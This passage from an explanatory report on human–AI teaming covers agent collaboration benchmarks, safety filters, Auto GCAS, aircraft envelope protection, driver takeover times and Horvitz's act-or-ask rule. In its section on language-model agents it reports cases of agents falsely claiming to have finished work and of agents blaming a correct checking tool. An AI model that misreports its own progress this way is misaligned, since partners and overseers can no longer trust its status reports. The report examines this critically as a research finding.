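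The low ratings are unsurprising because the AI players couldn't use the chat. They probably scored well partly because every emergency in the game needs a particular set of vehicles, often in a particular order, and a player who has learned the combinations can do well without being told much. In the drone crews, members held information that others needed, so a partner that failed to pass it on did more harm.

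### Do language-model agents meet the challenges?

The synthetic teammate could use only restricted English, and in 2022 the committee still counted natural language as an obstacle to human–AI teaming. Agents built on large language models have mostly removed that obstacle, so they are a good test of how much of the difficulty in teaming came from language.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks. In each task, the two agents had to add different features to the same software. The features were compatible but usually required changes to the same code. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged their work and tested the result. Pairs of agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 per cent of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that added both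 features.

Being able to message each other made no significant difference to the agents' success. They spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced clashing edits because they could agree on who would change which lines. But the messages didn't ensure that the two features worked together. In one case, the agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed what values their code should use.

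Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures to find their causes. In 42 per cent, one agent clearly explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if it hadn't been told, which is a failure to model the partner adequately. In 32 per cent, an agent did not do what it had promised. One agent said it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it done, but the check wasn't in the merged code. That agent broke the Basic Compact and failed to reveal its true status, which a human partner would find hard to guard against because the false report looks just like a true one. The other 26 per cent were breakdowns in communication, such as leaving a direct question unanswered.

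Work from later in 2026 describes similar problems. In a map-reading task in *CollabSim* (2026), an agent told its partner to continue south to a stone wall without checking that the partner could identify the wall. In *PARLEY* (2026), a set of cooperative puzzles, two agents declared that their grids matched perfectly while a checking tool still reported a difference, and they blamed the tool. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) concludes that current agents are unreliable at joint decisions when each has only part of the information, but finds that discussion sometimes helped them correct errors.

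Of the ten challenges, language-model agents come closest to meeting directability. A user can interrupt a coding agent and redirect it with a sentence, and experienced users often do. Agents partly meet the challenge of collaborative planning, since people can now revise an agent's plan in ordinary language. They also partly meet goal negotiation, which Khatua and colleagues saw in some successful runs, but rarely. The evidence suggests that agents fall short on the Basic Compact, adequate models, predictability and revealing status. Their status reports are fluent but may be false, which limits their use to a partner.

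They also do poorly at managing attention and limiting effort, because they repeat themselves and send messages that don't improve the result. Some of this effort falls on people. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), 13 people planned tasks with a group of agents and put less effort into checking as they tired. Interpreting signals is the hardest challenge to judge, because text-based experiments can't show whether an agent would understand a pilot's hesitation.

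These are mostly tests of agents with other agents. A person may compensate for a poor AI partner by asking again or checking its work, or may become as confused as the drone crews did. *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* (2026) argues that collaboration between people and language models also breaks down because they have trouble establishing shared assumptions and repairing misunderstandings, but it is a short poster paper. Newer models have also overtaken the agents in *CooperBench*, and neither agent could see the other's copy of the code, so the experiment removed most of the observability that coactive design calls for. A designer can restore it. *AECP* (2026), for example, proposes recording each agent's commitments and checking its code against them.

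There is very little evidence about people and agents working together for months. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies with human participants and found that researchers had concentrated on roles and coordination and paid much less attention to how teams form and improve over time.

### Is "teammate" the right word?

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks designers should drop the idea of AI as a teammate. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he states that computers are not teammates and cites Johnson and colleagues' coactive partners as an example of the mistake.

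Part of his case is that names create expectations. He points out that Tesla's "Autopilot" suggests more ability than the system has and can encourage drivers to pay less attention. "Teammate" suggests even more. A human teammate notices when you are in trouble, keeps promises and tells you when she can't do her part. Agents fail at much the same things in the experiments above, so someone who believes an agent is a teammate will check its work too little.

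The other part concerns responsibility. A machine can't explain itself, accept blame or lose its job as a human teammate can, so nobody bears whatever share of the responsibility people assign to it. Shneiderman wants designers to make human responsibility clear, and he prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which describe the machine as something a person uses. He denies that this requires less automation. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated and gives the surgeon finer control than she would have by hand, and she doesn't need to think of it as a colleague.

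The National Academies committee grants that these arguments have merit and that current AI falls well short of a good teammate. But it argues that teammates need not have equal authority, so people can team with an AI without giving up control. Military teams have long included dogs and other animals, though a search dog does not have the same standing as its handler. Whether team members are interdependent is separate from who controls whom. The committee keeps the word because it directs designers to three decades of research on what makes teams effective, and because more capable machines need more coordination.

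The committee is right that an interdependent machine can still be subordinate, just as members of a ship's crew are subordinate to their captain. But Shneiderman is worried about what users will infer, and most of them won't see a careful definition in a report. The committee accepts part of this point. It notes that people treat even robot vacuum cleaners as if they were human, and it advises against giving AI systems human-like features.

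His remedy also has a weakness. According to Neogi and colleagues, people start to respond socially to a machine when it seems to act independently, adapt and learn while working closely with them towards a shared goal. If so, much of the effect comes from how the machine behaves, and a chatty "supertool" that revised its own plans would probably mislead people as well. Researchers could test this by giving people the same machine under both names. The surgical robot is also an easy example, because the surgeon directs it throughout. An AI wingman chooses its own path while the pilot is busy with hers, and she has to be able to observe, predict and direct it whatever it is called.

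The word "teammate" is more useful to designers than to users, because it prompts designers to work out what each member needs from the other, while users may take it literally. Even for designers the benefit is uncertain, since the committee lists as an open question whether what works for human teams also works for teams that include an AI.

### Control when influence runs both ways

A supervisor influences her drone when she gives it a goal or steps in, whereas a pilot and her AI wingman influence each other continuously, because every turn one makes changes what the other can sensibly do next. Her influence therefore always meets the NATO group's condition that a person can affect the system. She also keeps her freedom of choice, including the final say over the pair, but the wingman's moves have often narrowed her options before she decides.

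A pilot flying with an AI wingman is better placed than a supervisor to understand a problem when it starts. Neogi and colleagues point out that the report usually cited for the claim that humans are bad at monitoring says only that they are poor passive monitors. The pilot monitors the wingman actively, because she uses its position to fly her own aircraft, so she has less to catch up on when something goes wrong. This also saves time, although there is little to spare when two fast aircraft fly close together. Prediction is the condition most likely to fail, because each member plans around what it expects the other to do, and a wrong guess by either can spoil both plans.

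Responsibility for a joint result is harder to assign when the AI works as a teammate. Suppose a pilot and her AI wingman nearly collide. The wingman turned left because the pilot had slowed down, and she had slowed down because she expected it to turn right. The flight recorders will show both moves in order but not whose mistake it was, because the wingman had authority over its own turn and the pilot was responsible for both aircraft.

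When an AI wingman has the authority to act but the pilot is responsible for what it does, Neogi and colleagues call this an authority–responsibility mismatch. They note that it creates extra work, because whoever is responsible has to monitor whoever has the authority. The more the pilot has to answer for the wingman's actions, the more closely she has to watch it, until she is supervising it again while flying her own aircraft.

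## How does an AI system act as a limit on human performance?

An aircraft's collision avoidance system monitors the pilot and can override her commands. She chooses the route, height and speed, and the system changes nothing she does for almost the whole flight. Its designers had to decide when it should step in and what it should do in place of her command. Control engineers call this kind of system a safety filter.

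### How a safety filter works

A safety filter checks each of the person's commands before the vehicle carries it out. Its designers define a safe set, which contains every state from which the vehicle can still avoid an accident. An aircraft 500 metres above a ridge is outside the safe set if it is diving too steeply to pull out. If a command would take the vehicle out of the safe set, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that would not. It passes all other commands unchanged.

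For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with brakes that can slow it by 6 m/s², needs 33.3 metres to stop (the square of its speed divided by twice the braking rate, or 400 ÷ 12). If the car is heading towards a parked lorry 40 metres away, the driver can still do as she likes for a moment. At 33.3 metres, only full braking will stop the car in time, so the filter applies the brakes fully whatever the driver does.

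Waiting until the last moment makes for a violent stop. A control barrier function is a way to step in more gradually. Aaron Ames and colleagues set out a widely used form in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2017) and applied it to cruise control. The barrier function, h, measures how much margin is left. For the car, h is the distance to the lorry minus the stopping distance, so it reaches zero at 33.3 metres. At every instant the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

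minimise (u − u_driver)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here u_driver is the acceleration the driver asks for and u is the one the car carries out. The first part keeps u as close as possible to what she wants. The second part limits how fast the margin may shrink: quickly while there is plenty of it, slowly when there is little, and not at all at zero. The designer picks γ, which sets how strict the limit is. For this car, the condition works out as u ≤ 6(γh/v − 1), where v is the speed. With γ at 1 per second, the filter allows the following at 20 m/s:

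| Distance to the lorry | Margin h | Highest acceleration the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 63.3 m | 30 m | +3 m/s² |
| 53.3 m | 20 m | 0 (steady speed) |
| 43.3 m | 10 m | −3 m/s² (half braking) |
| 33.3 m | 0 m | −6 m/s² (full braking) |

A driver who holds a steady speed notices nothing until 53.3 metres, when the car starts to brake, gently at first. If she is already braking harder than the filter requires, the filter passes her command unchanged. A larger γ gives her more freedom but makes the braking later and harsher. With a very large γ, the filter again starts to act at 33.3 metres.

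The mathematics guarantees that the car stops in time only if the measurements are right. If the last-moment filter's sensor places the lorry 10 metres nearer than it is, the car brakes unnecessarily at 43.3 metres, and the driver loses half a second in which she might have steered round the lorry. If the sensor places it 10 metres farther away than it is, the car brakes at 23.3 metres and hits the lorry at about 11 m/s, or 39 km/h.

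Adding a 10-metre safety margin would prevent the collision, because the car would start to brake at 33.3 metres even with the second error. But the car would also brake 10 metres early whenever the sensor is right, and 20 metres early when the sensor reads 10 metres short. So a designer who can't improve the sensor has to choose between more needless interventions and more crashes.

The filter's model of the car can also be wrong. If the filter is built for braking at 6 m/s² but a wet road allows only 3 m/s², it will start braking 33.3 metres from the lorry, as designed, and the car will hit the lorry at 14 m/s.

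### Auto GCAS on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is the real system behind Wednesday's flight. It was built to stop fighter pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground, which usually happens because they have passed out, become disoriented or fixed their attention on something else. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, states on its page *Auto GCAS* that such crashes account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. Most earlier systems only warned the pilot and depended on her to react (Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, 2011), so they could not help her if she was unconscious.

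The system works in five steps:

1. It tracks the aircraft's position and movement and compares them with a digital map of the terrain.
2. It keeps projecting the path the aircraft would take if it began to escape now, given what this aircraft can do.
3. When the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the system takes the controls. The Air Force Reserve Command describes this as happening at that very instant.
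4. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5g, five times the force of gravity, until the aircraft is sure to clear the ground.
5. It gives control back to the pilot with the wings level.

The second step makes the system a safety filter rather than just an altitude alarm. The system won't interfere when a pilot dives straight at a mountainside, as long as a pull-up would still clear it.

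The collision avoidance system's designers had three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because fighter pilots fly low on purpose, a sudden 5g pull can itself be dangerous, and pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The final test flight therefore included low flying over the canyons of the Sierra Nevada to check for needless recoveries, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*. Air Combat Command reports that the testing programme, which ended in 2010, recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure.

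Needless recoveries are hard to avoid on other kinds of flight. In simulation, one ground collision avoidance system prevented 98.5 per cent of crashes. But when engineers ran it against recordings of more than 8,000 real flights, they found that it would have taken over needlessly in over 30 per cent of them, especially near airports, where aircraft are supposed to approach the ground.

#### The pilot's override

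Pilots wanted the final say over their aircraft, so the test team at first let them override the system at any time. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, testing changed the team's mind. Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer on the project, said that even a slight push on the controls in the wrong direction during a recovery could send the aircraft below the minimum height. The recovery starts at the last possible moment, which leaves no room for the pilot to intervene, and a disoriented pilot is quite likely to push the wrong way.

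Official accounts disagree on how much control the pilot has now. The U.S. Air Force calls the system fully autonomous, which it defines as meaning that the pilot cannot intervene. Lockheed Martin says the system has a pilot override function. In one recovery the company describes, a student regained consciousness partway through and pulled harder, adding to what the system was already doing. On the F-35 fighter, according to Janes, the system first prompts the pilot to act and takes over only if the pilot does not respond.

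The National Academies committee classes the same system as adaptive automation, which changes how much it does during a task without the human telling it to. This label is compatible with "full autonomy", which means that the machine carries out the recovery alone and the pilot cannot stop it. "Adaptive automation" refers only to how the recovery starts, so it also allows for the override that Lockheed Martin describes.

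#### Lives saved and pilots' trust

In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch credited the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both figures come from organisations that built the system, and some of these pilots might have recovered by themselves. But Popular Science describes two F-16 pilots who passed out over Nevada about six months apart and would almost certainly have died without it. The US Navy plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

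Pilots were wary at first because they did not want to give up control and feared needless alerts, according to Service to America Medals, an awards programme for US government employees. The first save, weeks after installation, changed many minds. Joseph Lyons, an Air Force psychologist, and his colleagues found that test pilots' trust depended on the system not intervening needlessly and on recoveries that resembled what a pilot would do. In *Comparing Trust in Auto-GCAS Between Experienced and Novice Air Force Pilots* (2017), they found that novices trusted the system about as much as experienced pilots did, but reported more potential for complacency. These survey answers do not establish that novices fly lower or pay less attention. If they did, the count of lives saved would include some pilots who got into danger because they had the system.

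### Hard and soft limits

A person cannot push past a hard limit, but they can push through a soft limit's resistance or switch the limit off. Airliners are the standard comparison because the two largest manufacturers chose different types of limit.

Airbus has used hard limits since the A320 entered service in 1988. In normal operation, its flight computers prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees or loading the airframe beyond 2.5g, and they hold the aircraft short of a stall even if she pulls the stick all the way back. Engineers call this envelope protection, after the "envelope" of speeds, angles and loads in which an aircraft flies safely. On the Boeing 777, the controls push back when the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, but she can overpower them.

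The argument for a hard limit is that it lets a frightened pilot use the aircraft's full performance without having to judge where its limits are. When US Airways flight 1549 lost both engines over New York in 2009, its captain could pull the sidestick fully back just before landing on the Hudson River without risking a stall. But US investigators noted that the software enforcing the limit also weakened the aircraft's response to his last attempt to raise the nose.

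People who prefer soft limits point to emergencies that no designer planned for. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific, and its crew recovered by pulling around 5g, twice the Airbus limit. The aircraft was badly damaged but landed safely. This is a good argument against that limit in that dive, but less clearly one against envelope protection in general, which might have stopped the aircraft from rolling over. Hard limits also depend on working sensors, and when these fail the protections may switch off, as they did on Air France flight 447.

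### Speed assistance and emergency braking

Since July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union has had to include intelligent speed assistance, which compares the car's speed with the local limit. Manufacturers can satisfy the rule with a sound, a vibrating or stiffening pedal, or a system that reduces engine power. Only the last is a limiter in the strict sense, because the others leave it to the driver to slow down. Drivers can still override it by pressing the accelerator harder, or switch the system off until they next start the car.

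In *Intelligent speed adaptation* (2005), Oliver Carsten and Fergus Tate estimated that a speed limiter drivers couldn't override would prevent 37 per cent of fatal accidents in Britain, and that a version they could choose to use would prevent about half as many. These were model estimates from before such cars were common, but they illustrate why a regulator might want a limit drivers couldn't override, even if drivers would hate it.

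Automatic emergency braking has a much better record of real crashes. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, describe it as traded control, in which the human and the machine take turns and the machine may override the human when time is short. (In shared control, both act at once, for example through forces on the steering wheel.)

In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, compared cars with and without the technology. Cars that could both warn the driver and brake ran into the vehicle in front about 50 per cent less often than cars with neither feature, while cars that could only warn did so 27 per cent less often. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from letting the car brake, which supports the reasoning behind Auto GCAS. A larger 2025 study by PARTS,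 a partnership between carmakers and the US government, found a similar overall reduction of 49 per cent, and newer models did better than older ones.

The results for pedestrians are weaker, and they depend on what the sensors can detect. In a 2022 study, Cicchino found that braking systems designed to detect pedestrians reduced crashes with them by 27 per cent, but made no measurable difference on unlit roads at night. Automatic braking systems can also brake when there is no hazard. In 2022, US regulators opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after hundreds of drivers complained that their cars had braked with nothing in the way.

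### When the limiter is wrong

Needless braking is dangerous if another car is close behind, but a car that stops is usually safe. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so a limiter that acts on bad data may cause the danger it is meant to prevent.

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its nose suddenly dropped. People and trolleys hit the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the dive to one of three units that supply data to the flight computers. The unit had begun to send false spikes in the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. One spike falsely indicated an approaching stall, so the computers pushed the nose down to prevent it.

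Airbus had designed the software to handle a bad reading by ignoring the spike and using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if another spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the software could accept it as real. The captain pulled back on his stick, but the aircraft did not respond at first. The false command lasted less than two seconds, so an override probably would not have helped him. Investigators knew of no other such case in 28 million flight hours on that type of aircraft and its sister model, the A340. Airbus then changed the software.

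The Boeing 737 MAX had a worse failure, in a system designed to correct the aircraft's handling rather than to enforce a limit. Certification rules require the controls to take more force to pull as an aircraft nears a stall, but the MAX's larger engines made them feel too light at high angles of attack. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the tail surface to push the nose down in that situation.

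When a sensor reading was false, however, MCAS acted like a limiter with its boundary in the wrong place. It used only one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down during an ordinary climb. The pilots could stop it with the trim switches on their control columns, but it started again five seconds after they let go. They countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. In March 2019 the same thing happened to Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. Its crew cut the power to the tail motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. The two crashes killed 346 people.

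Boeing was known for letting pilots overpower the computer, but two crews could not overpower the original MCAS for long enough. The trim switches could override it in principle, but an override is not much use if the crew has to keep repeating it while they try to work out what is wrong. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack gets too high, and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter by pulling back.

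### Fixed rules and machine learning

Most of these systems contain little of what people now call AI. Engineers wrote their rules by hand, and the rules don't change with experience. Machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from examples, appears mainly in cars, where it identifies objects in camera images.

| System | What it limits | Can the human override it? | Machine learning? |
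|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Flight into the ground | Yes, according to Lockheed Martin | No sign of it; uses set algorithms and a terrain map |
| Airbus envelope protection | Bank, load, angle of attack | Not in normal operation | No |
| Boeing 777 protections | Bank, stall, speed | Yes, with more force | No |
| Emergency braking | Driving into an obstacle | Usually, by steering or accelerating | Often, to recognise vehicles and people |
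| EU speed assistance | Speed above the local limit | Yes | Often, to read road signs |

MCAS also used fixed rules, so unpredictable learning played no part in the accidents. Even a simple rule was dangerous when its input was wrong.

Fixed rules are useful in a limiter because engineers can check beforehand how it will respond to any given input. In cars, the decision to brake often still follows such a rule, for example one based on estimated time to collision, even when a learned system has detected the obstacle. But checking the rule doesn't establish that the obstacle is there. A camera system that mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian has the same effect as the faulty sensor in the braking example, and its errors are harder to list in advance than those of a radar with a known range of error.

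### Who has the last word

In limiter mode, the human initiates actions, but the AI system can restrict or block them inside a region whose boundary the designers set beforehand. Outside that region, she meets the NATO group's first two conditions for meaningful human control, freedom of choice and the ability to affect the system, more fully than a supervisor does, because every movement of the stick takes effect directly. She loses both at a hard limit but keeps them at a soft limit if she has the strength and time to use them.

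A pilot who has been flying by hand should also understand her situation better than one who has been watching a drone. But she may not notice when the system intervenes. Skoog says in Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight* that pilots saved by Auto GCAS most often don't realise they weren't the ones flying. This suggests that the recoveries are smooth, but a pilot who doesn't notice one can't learn from it until someone tells her about it.

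Auto GCAS gives the pilot as much time as possible by intervening only at the last instant, when she has almost none left. Its designers made that trade-off for her, much as the car's designer chose γ, the assumed braking rate and the safety margin. In setting each of these numbers, a designer also decides how many needless interventions are worth one avoided crash, so the choice is not purely technical.

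Prediction should be the easiest condition to meet as long as the pilot knows the rule exists, because a fixed rule does the same thing every time. Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual, so the crew of Lion Air 610 were trying to counteract a system nobody had told them about.

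## How does control pass between the human and the AI?

A handover is a transfer of control between human and AI during a task. For example, a collision avoidance system takes the controls from the pilot and returns them a few seconds later. Handovers also happen when the human is a supervisor, such as when a drone reaches something it can't handle and the pilot has to fly it herself. Designers have to decide who can start a handover and how much warning the other side gets. They also have to decide whether to use handovers at all, because a human and a machine can share control at the same time.

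### Traded and shared control

Under traded control, the human and the machine take turns at a task, while under shared control they do it at the same time. A driver who switches on cruise control trades control of her speed to the car. If the accelerator instead pushes back against her foot as she approaches another car, she and her own car share control of the speed. She can also share control of the steering while trading control of the speed.

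De Winter and colleagues use "shared control" only for tasks that either the human or the machine could do alone. A warning light doesn't count, because only the driver acts. The software that keeps an unstable fighter in the air doesn't count either, because no pilot could do that job. By this definition, Tuesday's pilot and her wingman don't share control, since each flies a separate aircraft.

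Their paper grew out of a debate they had staged for students over about ten years. Abbink argues for shared control in cars, de Winter for traded control, and Petermeijer tries to settle the matter.

Abbink wants the steering wheel to press gently towards the path the automation would take. The driver can follow the pressure or push against it without switching the system off. Because she never stops steering, she can feel when the automation starts to go wrong. Abbink blames the out-of-the-loop effect on trading control between driver and automation, not on automation itself. Airlines manage with traded control because their pilots are trained, work in pairs and usually have time to react, unlike drivers. He cites a 2008 simulator experiment in which a sensor failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers with shared control stayed in their lane, while everyone who had left the driving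 to the automation went off the road.

De Winter replies that sharing achieves little in ordinary driving. In one simulator study on a narrow road, drivers strayed an average of 8.7 centimetres from the lane centre when they steered by hand and 7.4 centimetres with shared steering. They also drove faster with shared steering, at 113 km/h instead of 106. Sharing can also cause conflicts. If the car starts to overtake when the driver wants to stay in her lane, they push the wheel in opposite directions.

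De Winter's case against shared control is stronger in emergencies. In another simulator experiment, drivers had to avoid a pedestrian with the help of automated steering, which sometimes failed or steered into oncoming traffic. De Winter uses the results to estimate what would happen in 1,000 such emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99 per cent of them and dangerously in the rest. He expects 10 collisions if the automation steers alone, 55 if it shares control and guides strongly, and 228 if it shares control and guides weakly. Shared control does worse because it still needs the driver to steer correctly. The 99 per cent figure is an assumption, but he calculates that automation alone would still lead to fewer collisions than shared control at 75 per cent.

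Abbink objects that emergency systems don't belong in the debate because they do what no driver could, and de Winter accuses him of excluding the counterexample. They disagree partly because they have different modes in mind. The drivers who left the road at the curve were supervising an automated car, whereas automated emergency steering is a limiter that takes over briefly. A car could share control in ordinary driving and still take over completely to avoid a pedestrian, though engineers would have to find a safe way to combine the two.

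Petermeijer thinks the choice depends on how complex the surroundings are, because that affects how early the car can warn its driver. Mercedes-Benz limited its first system of this kind to certain stretches of motorway and to 60 km/h, so that it could ask the driver to take over 10 seconds in advance. In city traffic, nobody knows how much warning there will be, so he wants drivers to keep their hands on or near the wheel. The rule is sensible, but his curves showing where each method works best are hypothetical. He also warns that drivers with their hands on the wheel may still not be paying attention.

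Few experiments directly compare traded and shared control. In a 2022 test-track study by Petermeijer and others, both used the same steering software, which drove the car close past a parked one. Drivers with traded control took over, which switched the automation off, while those with shared control corrected its steering but had to push against the wheel to do so. Drivers preferred shared control.

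### How long does a driver need to take over?

Whether a 10-second warning is enough depends on what the driver has to do in that time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the time from a request to take over, or from a critical event on the road, to the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. Takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

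Some of this variation has clear causes. Drivers holding a phone or tablet took 1.33 seconds longer to take over than drivers who weren't. Drivers who had already taken over once in the experiment were a second faster the next time. In a handful of studies, drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to requests with a sound or vibration than to purely visual ones.

Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer to take over when they had more time available. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, where there was no reason to hurry. A very short takeover time may therefore only show that the situation was urgent. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found that drivers with more time took over more slowly but better.

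The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds is a poor guide for designers. It comes almost entirely from simulators, and only five of the studies used a real car. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that averages hide the people who take much longer, and that crashes come from these outliers. They add that the analysis measured how fast people took over, not how well.

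Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, measured several stages of the takeover separately. They put 60 people in a simulator, with the automation driving at 120 km/h on a simulated German motorway. The most distracted drivers were playing Tetris on a tablet when the car signalled them to take over. The table gives the time by which 90 per cent of these drivers had completed each stage, and how far a car would travel in that time at a steady 120 km/h.

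| Stage | Time after the request | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3–4 s | 100–133 m |
| Had hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s | 200–233 m |
| Switched the automation off | 7–8 s | 233–267 m |
| Looked at the mirror and speedometer | 12–15 s | 400–500 m |

Most of the distracted drivers were therefore in control of the car several seconds before all of them had checked what was behind them or how fast they were going. Grasping the wheel is one practised movement, whatever the traffic, but understanding the traffic takes several glances, because a driver has to find the other cars, work out which of them matter and judge how they are moving. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge responding to transition demands*, a report on the UK government's website, cites estimates that drivers need 3 to 20 seconds to gain enough situation awareness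 after a request to take over. Glances at a mirror are only an indirect measure of understanding, because a driver can look without taking anything in.

Many experiments allow less time than this. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), a study of how to adapt takeover requests, the request came 7 seconds before the automation reached its limit. The automation switched off when the driver pressed a button or the car reached the limit, and the driver then had to steer out of the hazard. Seven seconds is about long enough for a distracted driver to get her hands on the wheel. If she isn't ready by then, a safer design would have the car slow down and stop.

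All these times assume that the car requests a takeover. Kuehn and colleagues designed their simulated car to detect its own limits perfectly, so it always made the request in time, but the Uber car in Tempe did not. Without a request, the person has to notice the problem as well as respond to it. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, people had to resolve conflicts that an automated system had missed. They took 12.1 seconds longer when the system normally did more of the work for them, and their workload was not significantly lower.

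### Adaptive and adaptable automation

Control can also pass in smaller steps, with the machine taking on slightly more or less of a task. In adaptive automation, such as Auto GCAS, the system sets its own level of automation, while in adaptable automation the human sets it. For example, a drone is adaptable if its pilot can choose whether it proposes a route or flies one without proposing it first.

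Switching levels is useful because one setting rarely suits a whole task. The simulator study *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle* found that more responsive steering made drivers work harder and steer less accurately on straight roads, but had the opposite effect in curves. Switching can also reduce workload and help people retain their skills, as short periods of manual work did in experiments cited by the National Academies committee.

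An adaptive system needs a trigger. The committee lists five kinds: set times, critical events, a drop in the person's performance, physiological signs such as heart rate, and predictions from a model of the person. The system's response to the trigger is just as important. *Adaptive automation*, a driving experiment, used visual distraction as the trigger in two opposite ways. In one version, the automation took over the steering when the driver looked away. In the other, it was already steering and handed control back. Drivers reported the lowest workload when the automation took over, which is unsurprising, since the other design gave them control when they were least ready for it. But the automated steering never failed in this experiment, so drivers lost nothing by relying on it.

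Handing control back to distracted drivers to make them pay attention is safe only if they have enough time to recover. The takeover studies suggest that they need longer than a moving car usually allows.

Adaptable automation avoids some of these problems, because a person who changes the level herself knows the change is coming and can prepare for it. But choosing a level is extra work, and she may be too busy to do it when she most needs help, or unable to do it at all, as when a pilot has passed out.

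Gloria Calhoun's review *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation* (2022) compared the two approaches. According to the National Academies committee's summary, there were few studies, but they generally favoured adaptable automation on workload, performance and preference. The preference result is the easiest to believe, since people tend to like having a choice. The workload result is more surprising because choosing takes effort, and it may not hold for tasks busier than those researchers have tested.

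*Teaming with Technology*, a 2025 conference paper that pools earlier studies, found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance. People's trust held up better when the system reacted to events or to their state, made the change visible and let them reverse it quickly. Opaque or badly timed switching could erode trust. These results are consistent with Calhoun's, because adaptive automation can be better than fixed automation and still be worse than automation that people adjust themselves.

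Giving people more choice doesn't always help. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) let people controlling uncrewed vehicles choose how much a decision aid explained about its advice. More explanation made people more accurate, but letting them choose the amount did not improve on a fixed setting. Because the experiment was about information rather than control, it is only indirect evidence against adaptable automation.

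The committee also cites a 2005 recommendation to combine the two approaches, which still seems right. The person can set the level of automation in normal conditions, and the system can change it when the person is overloaded, out of time or unconscious.

### When should an AI act, ask or hold back?

An AI that can start a handover needs a rule for when to do so. In 1999, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed one in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. He had built LookOut, an assistant that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

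Horvitz's rule is to choose whichever option has the highest expected utility. This is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. Suppose the right choice is worth 1, whether that means acting when the user wants action or holding back when she doesn't. Acting when she doesn't want it is worth −4, and failing to act when she does is worth 0. Asking costs 0.2 but always leads to the right choice. If p is the probability that she wants the action, the three options are worth:

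- Act: p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−4) = 5p − 4
- Hold back: p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p
- Ask: 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

The AI should hold back when p is below 0.2, because the value of holding back, 1 − p, is then greater than 0.8, the value of asking. It should act when p is above 0.96, because the value of acting, 5p − 4, is then greater than 0.8. Between 0.2 and 0.96, it should ask. If it couldn't ask, it should act whenever p was above about 0.83, where acting and holding back are worth the same. The option to ask therefore raises the threshold for acting alone from about 0.83 to 0.96.

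The thresholds move with the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the AI then needs to be surer before it acts. Here are some variations on the same example:

| Change to the example | Hold back below | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.96 |
| The user is busy, so asking costs 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A wrong action is easy to undo (worth 0) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
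| A wrong action is permanent (worth −49) | 0.2 | 0.996 |

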